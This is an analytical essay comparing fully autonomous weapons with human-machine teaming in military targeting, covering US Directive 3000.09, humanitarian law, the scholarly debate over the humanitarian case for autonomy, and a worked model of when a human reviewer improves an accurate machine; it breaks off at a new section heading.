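# Full Autonomy or Human-Machine Teaming in Targeting: What Better Machine Perception Favors

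## What do full autonomy and human-machine teaming mean in targeting?

Targeting is the military process of choosing what to attack and how, then checking the result. Software does a growing part of this work. Most of what it does is machine perception, which means detecting, classifying and tracking objects or people in data from cameras, radars and other sensors.

Armed forces can use such software in two broad ways. In human-machine teaming, machines find, sort or recommend targets and a person decides whether to attack. Under full autonomy, a person activates a weapon, and nobody then approves individual targets or attacks. Both can use the same camera and recognition software.

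### The targeting cycle

US military doctrine divides targeting into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Suppose an army fears missile attacks on a city behind its lines. It sends a drone to watch a stretch of countryside. A long truck is driving along a road there, and it might be a mobile missile launcher.

1. *Find.* The drone's camera produces more video than anyone can watch attentively. Detection software goes through the frames and marks shapes that resemble military vehicles. It draws a box around the truck and attaches a label ("launcher") and a score, say 0.8. (That does not mean an 80 percent chance that the truck is a launcher. The real chance depends, among other things, on how many ordinary trucks use the road.)
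2. *Fix.* The army needs an exact position and a firmer identification. From above, a crane truck can look a lot like a launcher. Software can set the video beside a radar image or radio signals from the same spot, and convert the position into map coordinates.
3. *Track.* The truck drives on, under trees and past other trucks. Tracking software predicts where it will come out and links the new sighting to the old one. If it links the wrong vehicle, the error carries through to every later step, however good the first identification was.
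4. *Target.* Now comes the choice of whether to attack, with which weapon and when. Software can count the people near the road, estimate the blast area of each available weapon, and suggest one that would arrive before the truck reaches the next village. Software that presents information or recommendations like these to a person who decides is a decision-support system.
5. *Engage.* The weapon flies to the truck. Terminal guidance, onboard software that steers a weapon over the last part of its flight, keeps it on the moving vehicle. If a bus pulls up alongside in the final seconds, the weapon's own camera may be the only sensor close enough to pick it up.
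6. *Assess.* Software compares images from before and after. Whether the truck burned is fairly easy to establish. Whether it was a launcher at all can be much harder, and an army that never checks will not learn how often its identifications are wrong.

In human-machine teaming, a person makes the decision about this particular truck at the fourth step. A machine can do nearly everything in the other five steps, as long as a person actually makes that decision. Under full autonomy, a person decides before the first step to attack a category of target, such as launchers of a certain type inside a certain area for the next two hours. Software then runs the sequence from finding to engaging.

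### Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons

The standard American definitions come from the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, after activation, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". This includes weapons that an operator can override, if they need no further input to attack.

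A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. The directive lets it do many other tasks without help, including finding, tracking and identifying possible targets, pointing them out to the operator, ranking the selected ones, timing the shot, and terminal guidance.

The distinction therefore depends on the word "select", and the directive is fairly precise about it. A particular formation of enemy tanks is a specific target group, but a model of tank is not. So an operator who picks out a particular truck on a particular road and fires a missile that steers itself there is using a semi-autonomous weapon, however capable the missile is. The same missile would be an autonomous weapon if the operator sent it to look for any launcher of a given type.

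Fire-and-forget missiles that lock on only after launch fit the scheme less neatly. The directive counts them as semi-autonomous if crews use tactics and procedures that maximize the chance that only the selected targets are in the seeker's view when it switches on. Because this condition covers what crews do and doesn't guarantee the result, a missile whose seeker switches on over the wrong stretch of road could hit something no one chose and still count as semi-autonomous.

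### In, on and out of the loop

A second vocabulary describes where the person stands during an attack.

With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack. The crew of a Reaper drone, for example, watches the video and fires each missile. The US Air Force is developing uncrewed jets, called collaborative combat aircraft, that fly alongside a crewed fighter and work in roughly the same way. Horowitz (2025) writes in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that these aircraft will do much of their own flying while a human pilot oversees the use of force.

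With a human on the loop, the system can attack by itself while a person watches and can stop it. Horowitz's example is the Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that has protected US Navy ships against missiles and aircraft since 1980. A sailor normally controls it directly. When more threats come in than a person can follow, the sailor can switch on an automatic mode that engages them faster than a human could.

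When humans are out of the loop, nobody supervises the individual attack or can be counted on to stop it. The usual example is the Israeli Harpy, a small uncrewed aircraft with a warhead. It circles over an area until a hostile radar transmits, then dives into the radar. Its perception is crude by current standards, since it homes in on a type of radio signal and cannot detect what is next to the radar.

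In the strict sense, human-machine teaming means having a human in the loop, who approves each attack. Harpy and the Phalanx in automatic mode are both fully autonomous because no one gives that approval, though a sailor beside the Phalanx can switch it off.

Horowitz, who worked in the Pentagon office that rewrote the directive for 2023, would rather drop the loop language because he thinks it suggests a continuous human supervision that even conventional weapons lack. He gives the example of a future air-to-air missile that uses computer vision to search for its target after launch, in a place with no communications, so no one can overrule it. He argues that this would still involve human judgment because a commander authorized the use of force and an operator launched the missile, just as with today's radar-guided missiles.

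This seems right about responsibility, since a person answers for the launch. But that person can answer for it without anyone having looked at the particular aircraft the missile hit, which is what matters if the worry is mistaken identity. The loop terms remain useful for the narrower question of whether anyone looked, as long as they refer to the individual attack and not to the mission.

### What the law demands of an attacker

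The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, applies to every weapon, autonomous or not. Three of its duties bear directly on targeting. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, contains the standard wording of these duties. The United States never ratified the treaty but accepts the basic duties as binding.

Distinction means that attackers may aim only at combatants, civilians taking a direct part in the fighting, and military objectives. If the truck is a crane on its way to a building site, no one may attack it.

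Proportionality forbids an attack when the civilian harm the attacker expects is excessive compared with the concrete military advantage. A launcher about to fire at a city may justify more risk to bystanders than an empty one on its way to a repair shop.

Taking precautions in attack means doing everything feasible to verify the target, choosing the weapon and the moment that put civilians least at risk, and calling off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one. An attacker must also call off a strike once the likely civilian harm has become excessive, as it might when the bus pulls up beside the launcher.

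Perception helps most directly with distinction. It also supplies facts for judging proportionality, such as how many people are near the road, but no sensor measures how much military advantage would justify a given number of deaths.

### Two kinds of error

An attacker can go wrong about the truck in two ways. A wrongful engagement is an attack on a person or object that is not a lawful target: the army destroys the crane truck. The opposite error is a missed lawful target: the army takes a real launcher for a crane and lets it go. (A wrongful engagement need not be a crime. The law judges commanders by the information reasonably available to them at the time.)

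Both errors matter for civilian protection. Missing a target can also lead to civilian deaths, usually on the other side of the front, because a launcher that escapes may fire on a city that evening.

Changing the score threshold for an attack reduces one error but increases the other. If the army attacks only when the software's score exceeds 0.95, it will hit fewer crane trucks but miss more launchers than if it attacks at 0.6. Better perception, from a sharper sensor or better training data, for example, can reduce both errors. A claim that a system makes fewer errors therefore means little unless it specifies which error and at what threshold.

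Directive 3000.09 acknowledges the trade-off. It says it aims to reduce the risk of "unintended engagements" to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives, and that this does not mean "achieving the lowest possible level of risk by never engaging targets".

The Department of Defense defines "unintended engagement" by what commanders and operators intended, and includes unacceptable levels of collateral damage. This differs slightly from wrongful engagement. If a commander mistakes the crane truck for a launcher after studying it and orders a strike, the weapon hits the target the commander picked. That engagement is wrongful but arguably not unintended. A comparison of machines with people should still count it, because misidentification by humans is a large part of what better perception might prevent.

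A strike can also have a bad outcome without either error. For example, the truck could be correctly identified as a launcher, but the strike could kill forty people in the market next to it. The target would be lawful, but the attack might still be illegal because it was disproportionate.

### What current rules require

Directive 3000.09 requires weapon designs that leave commanders and operators room for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate". It prohibits no type of autonomous weapon and, as Horowitz stresses, it does not require a human in the loop. The words do not appear in it, and he says that the omission was deliberate. (Nuclear weapons are the exception: a separate US policy document of 2022 promises a human in the loop for decisions about their use.)

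The directive requires extra review for many autonomous weapons. Three senior officials must approve such a weapon before formal development, and a slightly different group of three must approve it again before it enters service. Among other things, they verify that the weapon will finish its attacks within the time and area its commander intended, or else break off or get further input from an operator. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, as are supervised systems like the Phalanx that defend bases, ships or vehicles by shooting at objects and not people. In urgent cases, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review.

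In the launcher example, a weapon that hunts for launchers by itself would need both approvals, while one that attacks the single truck an operator selected would need neither, even if the operator considered the software's suggestion for only two seconds. For both kinds of weapon, the directive requires training and an interface that trained operators can readily understand. It does not apply to systems that are not weapons, so it would seem to exclude a stand-alone decision-support system.

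Officials describe the policy inconsistently. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Defense Department official says that under Directive 3000.09 a human operator has always been in the loop when the military uses autonomous capabilities, but the directive contains no such rule. The article also reports that US Senator Ruben Gallego had written to ask the defense secretary what considerations were going into an update. That update was still pending in late July 2026, when Tan (2026) noted in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that "autonomous weapons" has no agreed meaning.

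No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. States have discussed one for years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 parties and restricts particular types of arms through separate protocols. Its review conference in Geneva ended on November 21, 2026, with the parties agreeing to spend two years on the "elaboration" of an international instrument. Some states had refused the word "negotiate", the conference president told AFP (*Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, The New Indian Express, 2026). About 100 countries wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed, according to AFP (*States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*, Geo News, 2026).

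It is not yet settled whether the instrument will be legally binding. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reports in *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026) that a group of government experts will draft the text by consensus, without prejudging its legal nature. The group will report in 2028 with a recommendation on whether to adopt the text as a binding protocol. Any single state can block that recommendation, and even a protocol would bind only the states that join it.

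The conference also endorsed a set of "elements" that the experts had adopted in September. Much like the US directive, these elements describe an autonomous weapon as one that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention by an operator. They exclude cases in which the person who plans or carries out the attack chooses both the specific target and the timing. The description would therefore not cover a strike on the truck on the road if a human made both choices, even if that person relied heavily on AI.

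For the weapons they cover, the elements call for a responsible chain of human command, suitable limits on target types, duration and area, and a way to halt the weapon where feasible. They also call for safeguards against automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The International Committee of the Red Cross objected that the experts had mostly restated general principles. It wants a treaty banning autonomous weapons that target people or whose behavior no one can predict, but the experts agreed on neither ban.

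## Does the humanitarian argument support autonomous weapons or better-informed humans?

Some people who resist a ban on autonomous weapons do so for the sake of civilians. Soldiers make terrible mistakes and sometimes commit crimes, they argue, and machines could eventually do better. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, developed this case with US Army funding. Kevin Jon Heller, a professor of international law in Copenhagen, has given it a long legal defense. Their combined argument goes roughly like this:

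1. Soldiers wrongly kill civilians because of fear, anger, fatigue and biased thinking, and training does little to change that.
2. Machines have no such emotions and do not need to protect themselves.
3. Machines will eventually perceive the battlefield better than soldiers do.
4. So, at least in some situations, autonomous weapons will eventually comply with the law of armed conflict better than soldiers.
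5. Where they do, armed forces may use them, and may even have a duty to.

### The case against soldiers and for machines

*The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, by Arkin, cites a 2006 survey of American soldiers and Marines in Iraq. About 10 percent reported mistreating noncombatants, which meant unnecessarily hitting or kicking someone or damaging property. Those with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to report doing so as those with low levels. Forty-five percent of soldiers and 60 percent of Marines did not agree that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent noncombatant. This is mostly evidence about conduct on the ground, and better perception does not stop anyone from mistreating a person they already know to be a civilian.

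Honest mistakes matter more for targeting. In *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), Heller cites one estimate that misidentification caused 70 percent of civilian deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq, and another that puts the share in Afghanistan at 50 percent. He also describes a 1993 experiment in which naval air-defense officers judged the threat from approaching aircraft in six 18-minute scenarios, using radar emissions, flight schedules, intercepted messages and other clues. The officers gave extra weight to evidence that supported their final conclusion and neglected base rates, meaning how common each kind of aircraft was. Experienced officers showed the same biases as trainees. Heller reviews attempts to reduce such biases through training and finds that warnings, feedback and appeals to take more care achieve very little.

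The humanitarian case for autonomous weapons is mostly a prediction about what robots will be able to do. Arkin, in *Ethical Robots in Warfare* (2009), points out that a robot can hold its fire when it is unsure what it has found, because no soldier dies if the enemy shoots first. It can carry sensors that people lack and combine more sources of information in less time. It need not suffer from "scenario fulfillment", the tendency of people under stress to fit new information to what they already believe. It could also monitor the soldiers beside it and report their violations.

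Heller also argues that distinguishing combatants from civilians often takes less insight into human minds than critics suppose, because the law relies on visible signs such as a uniform, raised hands or a white flag. A machine that recognizes those signs does not have to infer what anyone intends. He accepts that some cases are harder, such as civilians who may or may not be taking part in the fighting.

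Both men limit their claims. Arkin says "ultimately" is the key word in his thesis, and he lists superior target discrimination among the problems engineers have yet to solve. In *Communications of the ACM*, Arkin (2015) recommended autonomous weapons only for narrow missions, such as guarding a perimeter or countering snipers, and only in wars between states, where they would encounter fewer civilians. He wanted them to work alongside soldiers rather than replace them, and he supported a moratorium in the meantime.

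### Asaro's reply

Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology and a founder of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, answers the humanitarian argument in *On banning autonomous weapon systems* (2012) without disputing that machines might become better at identifying targets. He makes two points about what would follow if they did.

He says remote control already takes soldiers out of danger without automating the decision to kill. An operator far from the fighting avoids many of the pressures that lead frightened people to shoot too soon.

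A system that outperformed people at telling civilians from combatants "could just as easily be used as an advisory system". Software that works out how to destroy a target with the least harm to bystanders can likewise advise the person who chooses the attack.

Suppose the truck that might be a missile launcher is actually a crane truck, and new software recognizes crane trucks much better than any analyst. An autonomous weapon with this software would leave the truck alone. But an analyst who reads "crane truck" on the screen can leave it alone too, so the driver survives under either arrangement.

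Asaro argues that the person reviewing targets needs time to deliberate, suitable training and good information, and must answer for the result. Somebody with little training who has to approve a stream of listed targets "may be no better than an automaton", he writes. He also holds that human review is a moral requirement however well machines perform, but the advisory-system reply does not depend on this, so it should trouble even someone who cares only about how many civilians die.

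In 2015 Arkin welcomed the idea of software that gives soldiers ethical advice during combat, but he did not compare it with the autonomous weapons he was defending.

### Which advantages need an autonomous weapon?

Some of the benefits on Arkin's list are almost as great when a human makes the decision. A radar that can see through walls works equally well whoever decides to fire. Software can combine twenty sources of information for an officer as well as for a weapon, if the officer has time to look at the result. A machine can also watch for violations without being armed.

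Like autonomous weapons, remotely operated weapons make it easier to hold fire, because their operators can risk losing a drone while they wait for a better view. A soldier in a doorway does not have that freedom, even with better information, because waiting a few seconds could be fatal.

Emotion and bias are a harder problem for Asaro's argument, because remote operators can still be angry, tired or too eager to agree with their colleagues. Arkin also worries about "numbed killing". Drawing on historians of combat, he argues that distance makes it easier for people to forget that their work kills human beings. If he is right, remote control may make operators indifferent even though it reduces their fear.

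The USS *Vincennes*, an American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, best shows the difficulty. Arkin uses it as an example of scenario fulfillment. Heller adds that the ship's Aegis combat system correctly showed the aircraft climbing, but the crew ignored this, believed it was descending, and fired. This counts against the assumption that people with better information will use it, but it doesn't show that the ship would have done better without the crew. An aircraft can be climbing and still be hostile, and neither Arkin nor Heller shows that Aegis alone would have identified this one as an airliner.

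### The missing premise

The humanitarian argument compares autonomous weapons with soldiers. It supports autonomous weapons over better-informed humans only if removing the person from a process that already uses the same AI further reduces wrongful engagements.

Invented numbers show why this doesn't follow from the rest. Suppose that in 100 attacks on presumed launchers, unaided soldiers hit 10 crane trucks and an autonomous weapon hits 4, while both miss the same share of real launchers. That is a big improvement, and it is all that is claimed in the fourth step of the argument. Now suppose the soldiers get the weapon's perception. If they then hit 2 crane trucks, the autonomous weapon wrongly hits twice as many as the best available alternative. If they hit 6, removing the soldiers spares two trucks. The original figures of 10 and 4 are compatible with both outcomes.

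Heller does offer some support for the missing premise. He argues against requiring "meaningful human control" over every attack, citing research on how people who work with machines trust them too much, trust them too little, or fail to pay attention when it matters.

These weaknesses don't all support the same conclusion. A person who trusts the machine too much and approves everything it proposes adds no misidentifications, because the team hits the same 4 crane trucks the machine would have hit alone. The same is true of inattention if it leads to automatic approval. Too little trust can do harm, but the kind of harm depends on what the person is allowed to do. A distrustful person who can only veto the machine's proposals will let more launchers escape but cannot add wrongful engagements. A person can add those only if allowed to attack things the machine advised against. The machine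 alone would produce fewer wrongful engagements only if such attacks outnumbered the machine errors that people catch.

There are four arrangements to compare, because an autonomous weapon may or may not have a supervisor who can stop it. The table shows what each comparison could establish if its second arrangement produced fewer wrongful engagements than its first.

| Comparison | What the result would show | What it would leave open |
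|---|---|---|
| Unaided soldier and AI-assisted human | Machine perception helps people who decide | Whether people should keep deciding |
| Unaided soldier and supervised autonomous weapon | The weapon and its supervisor together outperform a force without AI | Whether the supervisor contributed anything |
| Unaided soldier and unsupervised autonomous weapon | The weapon outperforms a force without AI | Whether the same AI would save more people as an adviser |
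| AI-assisted human and supervised autonomous weapon | A power to stop attacks protects civilians better than a duty to approve each one | Whether the weapon needs a supervisor |
| AI-assisted human and unsupervised autonomous weapon | Removing the human reduces wrongful engagements | Whether a supervisor would reduce them further |
| Supervised and unsupervised autonomous weapon | The supervisor does more harm than good | Whether a person who approves each attack would do better still |

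Testing the missing premise requires a fair comparison between an AI-assisted human and an autonomous weapon. Both need the same sensors and software. If only the weapon has a new thermal camera, the result will mainly measure the camera's effect. Both should also miss about the same share of lawful targets, because there is a trade-off between missing lawful targets and attacking unlawful ones.

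For a well-equipped army, the unaided soldier is an outdated baseline. The legal scholar Marta Bo makes this objection to Heller in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025), noting that states already treat human-machine teaming as their default way of using military AI, so the important question is how those teams work. According to ICT4Peace's *Bombing Clouds* (2026), AI-assisted systems reportedly helped US forces identify, locate and prioritize about 1,000 targets in Iran in 24 hours.

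The humanitarian argument also assumes that the number of attacks stays the same. If 4 percent of 1,000 targets in a day were wrong, there would be 40 wrong targets. A staff without AI that got through 100 targets with a 10 percent error rate would produce 10. (Only the 1,000 comes from the report; the other numbers are made up.) A more accurate process can therefore kill more civilians if it is also much faster. This is a problem for AI-assisted humans as much as for autonomous weapons.

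### Can anyone make the comparison?

The *Harvard National Security Journal* published Bo's essay in 2025 as part of a symposium on Heller's article. The other critics in the symposium were Elke Schwarz, a political theorist, and Neil Renic, who works on the ethics of war.

Schwarz and Renic (2025) argue in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* that Heller compares real, flawed humans with an ideal machine, when he should compare them with autonomous violence as it actually occurs. They also criticize his accuracy figures for machines. One, 94.78 percent, comes from a company whose software sorts photos of consumer products. Another, nearly 95 percent, comes from a promotional video for a weapon detector meant for places like shopping malls and hotels. They are plainly right about the figures, since targets in war can be camouflaged or obscured by smoke, and objects in product photos usually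 are not.

They go further and say that a side-by-side comparison isn't productive, partly because the law of armed conflict presupposes human agents. Heller, in *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2025), replies that anyone who refuses the comparison must reject autonomous weapons even if the weapons would kill fewer civilians. If his critics merely doubt that machines will ever do better, evidence could settle the disagreement.

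His own test is "strictly relational". An army may use an autonomous weapon in a particular combat situation only if the weapon can comply with the law there at least as well as human soldiers. The test requires no fixed level of accuracy. He thinks machines may need decades to pass it in close fighting in a dense city, and perhaps never will, but they might pass fairly soon in the air and at sea. The burden of proof is on the state that wants to use the weapon.

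Bo's main difficulty with such a test is the lack of statistics on human error in targeting to compare with a machine's. She adds that nobody has agreed what error rate would be too high for a machine. Heller calls this a legitimate concern but answers that psychologists have studied decisions under stress, that armed forces have extensive data on how accurately soldiers shoot, and that figures on misidentification also exist.

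I don't think this fully meets the objection.

The estimate that misidentification caused 70 percent of civilian deaths does not measure how often soldiers misidentify targets. Calculating that rate would require knowing how many attacks they made and in how many they misidentified the target. Shooting accuracy is a separate matter, because a soldier can hit the person he aimed at and still have chosen the wrong person. Where poor aim is the problem, terminal guidance can help while a human still picks the target.

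The lack of data on soldiers' error rates weakens Heller's case more than his critics', because he puts the burden of proof on the state. If nobody knows how often soldiers err in a given situation, the state cannot show that its weapon errs less. But the missing data doesn't support the case for AI-assisted humans either, since their error rates are just as poorly known.

Heller also argues that machines are easier to improve than soldiers, because they can train on far more situations and no exercise can give a soldier a realistic fear of death. This is a good reason to expect better software, but a weaker reason to expect autonomous weapons to beat assisted humans, because better software would also give those humans better advice.

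### Heller on human-machine teams

In his reply, Heller agrees with Bo that human-machine teaming deserves study but says she overstates the point, since some states, especially poorer ones, will use autonomous weapons as direct replacements for soldiers. His example is a Ukrainian quadcopter that locked onto a man and then followed him without a pilot. The example gives his claim little support if a person chose the man as the target, because the software then provided only terminal guidance, replacing the pilot's flying but not the decision to attack.

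Bo fears that decision-support systems hamper their users by shaping their choices. Heller objects to the word "hamper", saying that such a system "enables" soldiers if it helps them identify lawful targets more accurately and so reduces civilian harm. Whether it helps in this way is an empirical question. With this reply, Heller comes very close to Asaro's position and concedes that AI-assisted humans may be better than the soldiers in his original comparison.

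On automation bias, he replies that trusting a machine too much is a problem only when its recommendations are wrong. When they are right, the problem is more likely to be a person who trusts the machine too little. He concludes that humans should be in the loop if we cannot trust autonomous weapons, and out of it if we can.

That conclusion treats trust as all or nothing. A machine that is right about 96 trucks in 100 is trustworthy by most standards, but it is still wrong about 4. Whether a person should check it depends on how many of those 4 errors the person would catch and how many launchers would get away because of the check, and we can't work out either from the machine's accuracy alone.

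In 2023, Heller argued that the legal duty to take constant care to spare civilians would require a state to use autonomous weapons if they caused fewer civilian casualties than soldiers. By the same logic, a state would have to give the AI to a human instead if that would reduce casualties still further.

Bo writes that the potential for error with AI decision support can be even greater than with autonomous weapons, because of the speed and scale at which armies use it and the general climate of risk. This claim is at odds with her side of the debate. She gives no error rates for either, but if she were right about them, this would be evidence for the missing premise. It may be fairer to read her as describing bad teaming, in which people approve targets so quickly that they hardly decide anything. Schwarz and Renic cite the US targeting program Maven, where an operator could approve up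 to 80 targets in an hour, or one every 45 seconds.

### Whose reliability?

Nathan Wood (2024), in *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons*, argues that a weapon is reliable only for a particular task, in particular conditions and with particular users. He therefore thinks it is a mistake to treat error rates as belonging to a weapon or a person, as the discussion so far has done. For example, a rifle that almost never jams in a laboratory may jam often in a sandy desert. A trained marine who keeps the sand out can still get good results from it there, perhaps better than a novice gets in the laboratory.

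Wood applies this to anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radio signals much as the Harpy does. Such a missile may well hit a civilian transmitter if it is fired near one. Wood says this is predictable behavior, not a malfunction, and the fault is with whoever fired the missile there. Wood (2026) later argues in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* that the legal principle of distinction is mainly about uses of weapons, so the limits of machine discrimination restrict where and how armies may use autonomous weapons but cannot justify a blanket ban.

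This helps Heller against critics who say that autonomous weapons can never distinguish civilians from combatants. It also fits his practice of judging each situation separately. But it equally weakens the general claim that machines will identify targets better than soldiers. An accuracy figure from product photos is the kind of context-free number that Wood warns against.

Wood proposes comparing people who use autonomous weapons with people who use traditional ones. That leaves out people who use AI to help them decide, although they fit his account well. The same software may be reliable with a practiced analyst who has ten minutes and unreliable with an exhausted one who has twenty seconds.

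This complicates Asaro's reply too. Perhaps an army can "just as easily" install the software as an adviser, but it still wouldn't know how well its officers would use the advice. A laboratory test in which the software recognizes 96 trucks out of 100 wouldn't measure that. To find out, the army would have to test the officers with the software, and the weapon without the officers, on the same trucks under the same conditions.

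## When does a human reviewer make an accurate machine more accurate?

Suppose software labels each truck on a road as a launcher or a crane truck, and an analyst reviews every label and can change it. The analyst will correct some of the software's mistakes but also change some correct labels to wrong ones. Better software leaves fewer mistakes to correct and more correct labels that the analyst could get wrong, so a review that makes mediocre software more accurate can reduce accuracy when the software is excellent.

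### The break-even condition

Let *m* be the share of calls the machine gets right. The reviewer corrects a share *c* of its errors and wrongly overturns a share *w* of its correct calls. The team is right when a correct call survives the review or the reviewer fixes a wrong one:

team accuracy = *m*(1 − *w*) + (1 − *m*)*c*

This is higher than *m* only if the corrections, (1 − *m*)*c*, outnumber the spoiled calls, *mw*. In other words, review helps only if

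*c*/*w* > *m*/(1 − *m*)

For a machine that is right 90 percent of the time, a reviewer improves accuracy only if they are more than nine times as likely to overturn a wrong call as a correct one. At 99 percent accuracy, the reviewer must be more than 99 times as likely, and at 99.9 percent, more than 999 times.

Take a reviewer who corrects half of the machine's errors and overturns 5 percent of its correct calls, a ratio of 10. With 1,000 trucks and a 90 percent machine, this reviewer fixes 50 labels and spoils 45, a gain of five. With a 99 percent machine, the same reviewer fixes 5 and spoils about 50, and accuracy drops from 99 percent to about 94.5. (Holding *c* fixed is generous, since reviewers tend to check less carefully when errors are rare.)

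To improve accuracy, a reviewer must be right in more than half of their overrides, because each override either corrects a wrong label or makes a correct one wrong. This is hard to do. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied judges who saw an algorithm's recommendation when setting bail. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and the other 10 percent did better.

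A reviewer who overrides the machine only with good reason can help even if she is a fairly poor judge of trucks and less accurate than the machine overall. She has to be more accurate than the machine only if she ignores it and decides every case afresh, because the team is then exactly as accurate as she is. If she instead corrects 2 of the 10 errors that a 99 percent accurate machine makes in 1,000 labels and spoils 1 of its 990 correct ones, the team gets one more label right than the machine would alone. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, calls this balance appropriate reliance and treats it as a requirement for synergy, in which the human and AI together do better than either one alone.

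### A reviewer who can only veto

The condition above assumes that destroying a crane truck is as bad as letting a launcher escape, and that the reviewer can change any label. But a reviewer in targeting may see only the attacks the machine proposes and may only be able to refuse them.

Suppose the software follows 1,000 vehicles, or tracks, of which 50 are launchers and therefore lawful targets. It detects 95 percent of the launchers and raises a false alarm on 2 percent of the other 950 vehicles, so on average it proposes attacks on 47.5 lawful targets and 19 unlawful ones. The reviewer vetoes 60 percent of the false alarms but also 10 percent of the detected launchers, which leaves 42.75 lawful targets and 7.6 wrongful engagements. The army therefore gives up 4.75 launchers to avoid 11.4 wrongful engagements, or about 0.42 launchers for each wrongful engagement avoided.

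If the army's machine instead has false alarms on only 0.1 percent of the other vehicles, the remaining errors are hard to spot. The reviewer vetoes just 10 percent of them, along with 5 percent of the launchers. This prevents 0.095 wrongful engagements but makes the army miss 2.375 launchers, or 25 launchers for each wrongful engagement prevented.

| | Lawful targets attacked | Wrongful engagements | Tracks handled correctly |
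|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker machine alone | 47.5 | 19 | 97.9% |
| Weaker machine with veto | 42.75 | 7.6 | 98.5% |
| Better machine alone | 47.5 | 0.95 | 99.7% |
| Better machine with veto | 45.125 | 0.855 | 99.4% |

All these figures are illustrative. The number of launchers wrongly vetoed for each wrongful engagement prevented is sixty times higher with the better machine. Most of that increase comes from the mix of targets proposed. The better machine proposes 50 launchers for every unlawful target, while the weaker one proposes 2.5, a twentyfold difference. The reviewer's poorer record with the better machine accounts for the remaining factor of three. The veto on the better machine lowers overall accuracy but still prevents about one wrongful engagement in every 10,500 tracks.

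Whether preventing one wrongful engagement justifies letting 25 launchers escape depends on how much an army, or the public behind it, values civilian life. Escaped launchers may also kill civilians. If one in ten went on to kill as many as a wrongful engagement does, the reviewer's veto would lead to 2.5 times as many civilian deaths as it prevented. If only 0.42 launchers escaped for each wrongful engagement prevented, the veto would clearly be worthwhile.

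AI systems that check other AI systems' work face the same kind of trade-off between missed errors and false alarms. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), giving an AI overseer a detailed record of how the work was done cut its missed errors from 1.4 percent to zero but raised its false alarms from 39 to 60 percent. That is worthwhile only if a missed error is at least about fifteen times as harmful as a false alarm.

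An army can also reduce wrongful engagements without a veto, by raising the score at which the machine proposes an attack. If a higher threshold cut the weaker machine's unlawful targets from 19 to 7.6 and screened out only 3 launchers, it would be better than the reviewer, who screens out 4.75 launchers for the same reduction. The reviewer is worth having only if she can tell apart trucks that the machine scores the same.

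### Where useful corrections come from

Angelova and colleagues found suggestive evidence that the bail judges who beat the algorithm were more likely to use relevant private information. In targeting, a liaison officer might call to say that a construction company is moving cranes along the road this morning. Software that works only from the drone's video cannot detect this, however good it becomes at interpreting video.

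A reviewer who relies on the same sensors as the software can catch fewer of its mistakes. If a crane truck looks like a launcher in every frame, a reviewer watching those frames will probably make the same mistake as the software. Suppose 15 of the weaker machine's 19 false alarms look like launchers to anyone who has only the video. Even a reviewer who catches all the others can stop just 4. If she still vetoes 10 percent of the launchers, she loses about 1.2 launchers for each false alarm she stops, nearly three times as many as in the earlier example. People and software read images differently, so their errors won't coincide completely. But a radar image or an observer on the ground might reveal what the camera didn't record, which more time with the video can't do.

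A medical example in Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, illustrates the value of independent evidence. One patient in 1,000 has a disease. A doctor and an AI each flag 70 percent of the sick and 1 percent of the healthy. After one flag, the chance that the patient is sick is 6.5 percent, and a second flag based on independent evidence raises it to 83.1 percent. If both flags always came from the same blemish on the same X-ray, the chance would still be 6.5 percent after the second.

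People tend to overlook the evidence they share with an AI and treat agreement as confirmation. Amin and colleagues model a person who counts shared evidence twice when estimating a quantity, rather than making a yes-or-no call. If the person already has less than half of the AI's information, the AI's advice always helps. If the person has more than half, advice from a weak AI makes their estimate less accurate. As the AI improves, it eventually does better alone than the assisted person, but only because of the double-counting. Someone who weighed the evidence perfectly would always add some accuracy.

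How closely human and machine errors match in targeting is an open question, and evidence from other tasks varies widely. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) compared people's forecasts with those of GPT-5 models and found that their errors had a correlation of 0.96 on one set of forecasting questions but 0.22 on the results of social science experiments. They also prove that a person who is unsure how good an AI is can guarantee a benefit from it much more easily when their errors tend to offset each other.

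Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, show that a team can be more accurate than either of its members even if both do worse in the same conditions. For example, the analyst and the software may both do worse at night. If the software is still better than the analyst at night, and the analyst is better by day, a team that knows this can rely more on whichever is better at the time.

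This affects which software an army should buy. In Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, the business-school researcher Alex Moehring argues that a slightly weaker AI can produce a better team if it draws on information the human doesn't already have. Reviewers also need to know what information the software used, but *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables* (2022) points out that they often don't. An analyst who doesn't know whether the software used the radar image can't tell whether her own reading of it adds new evidence.

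### Handing over only the uncertain cases

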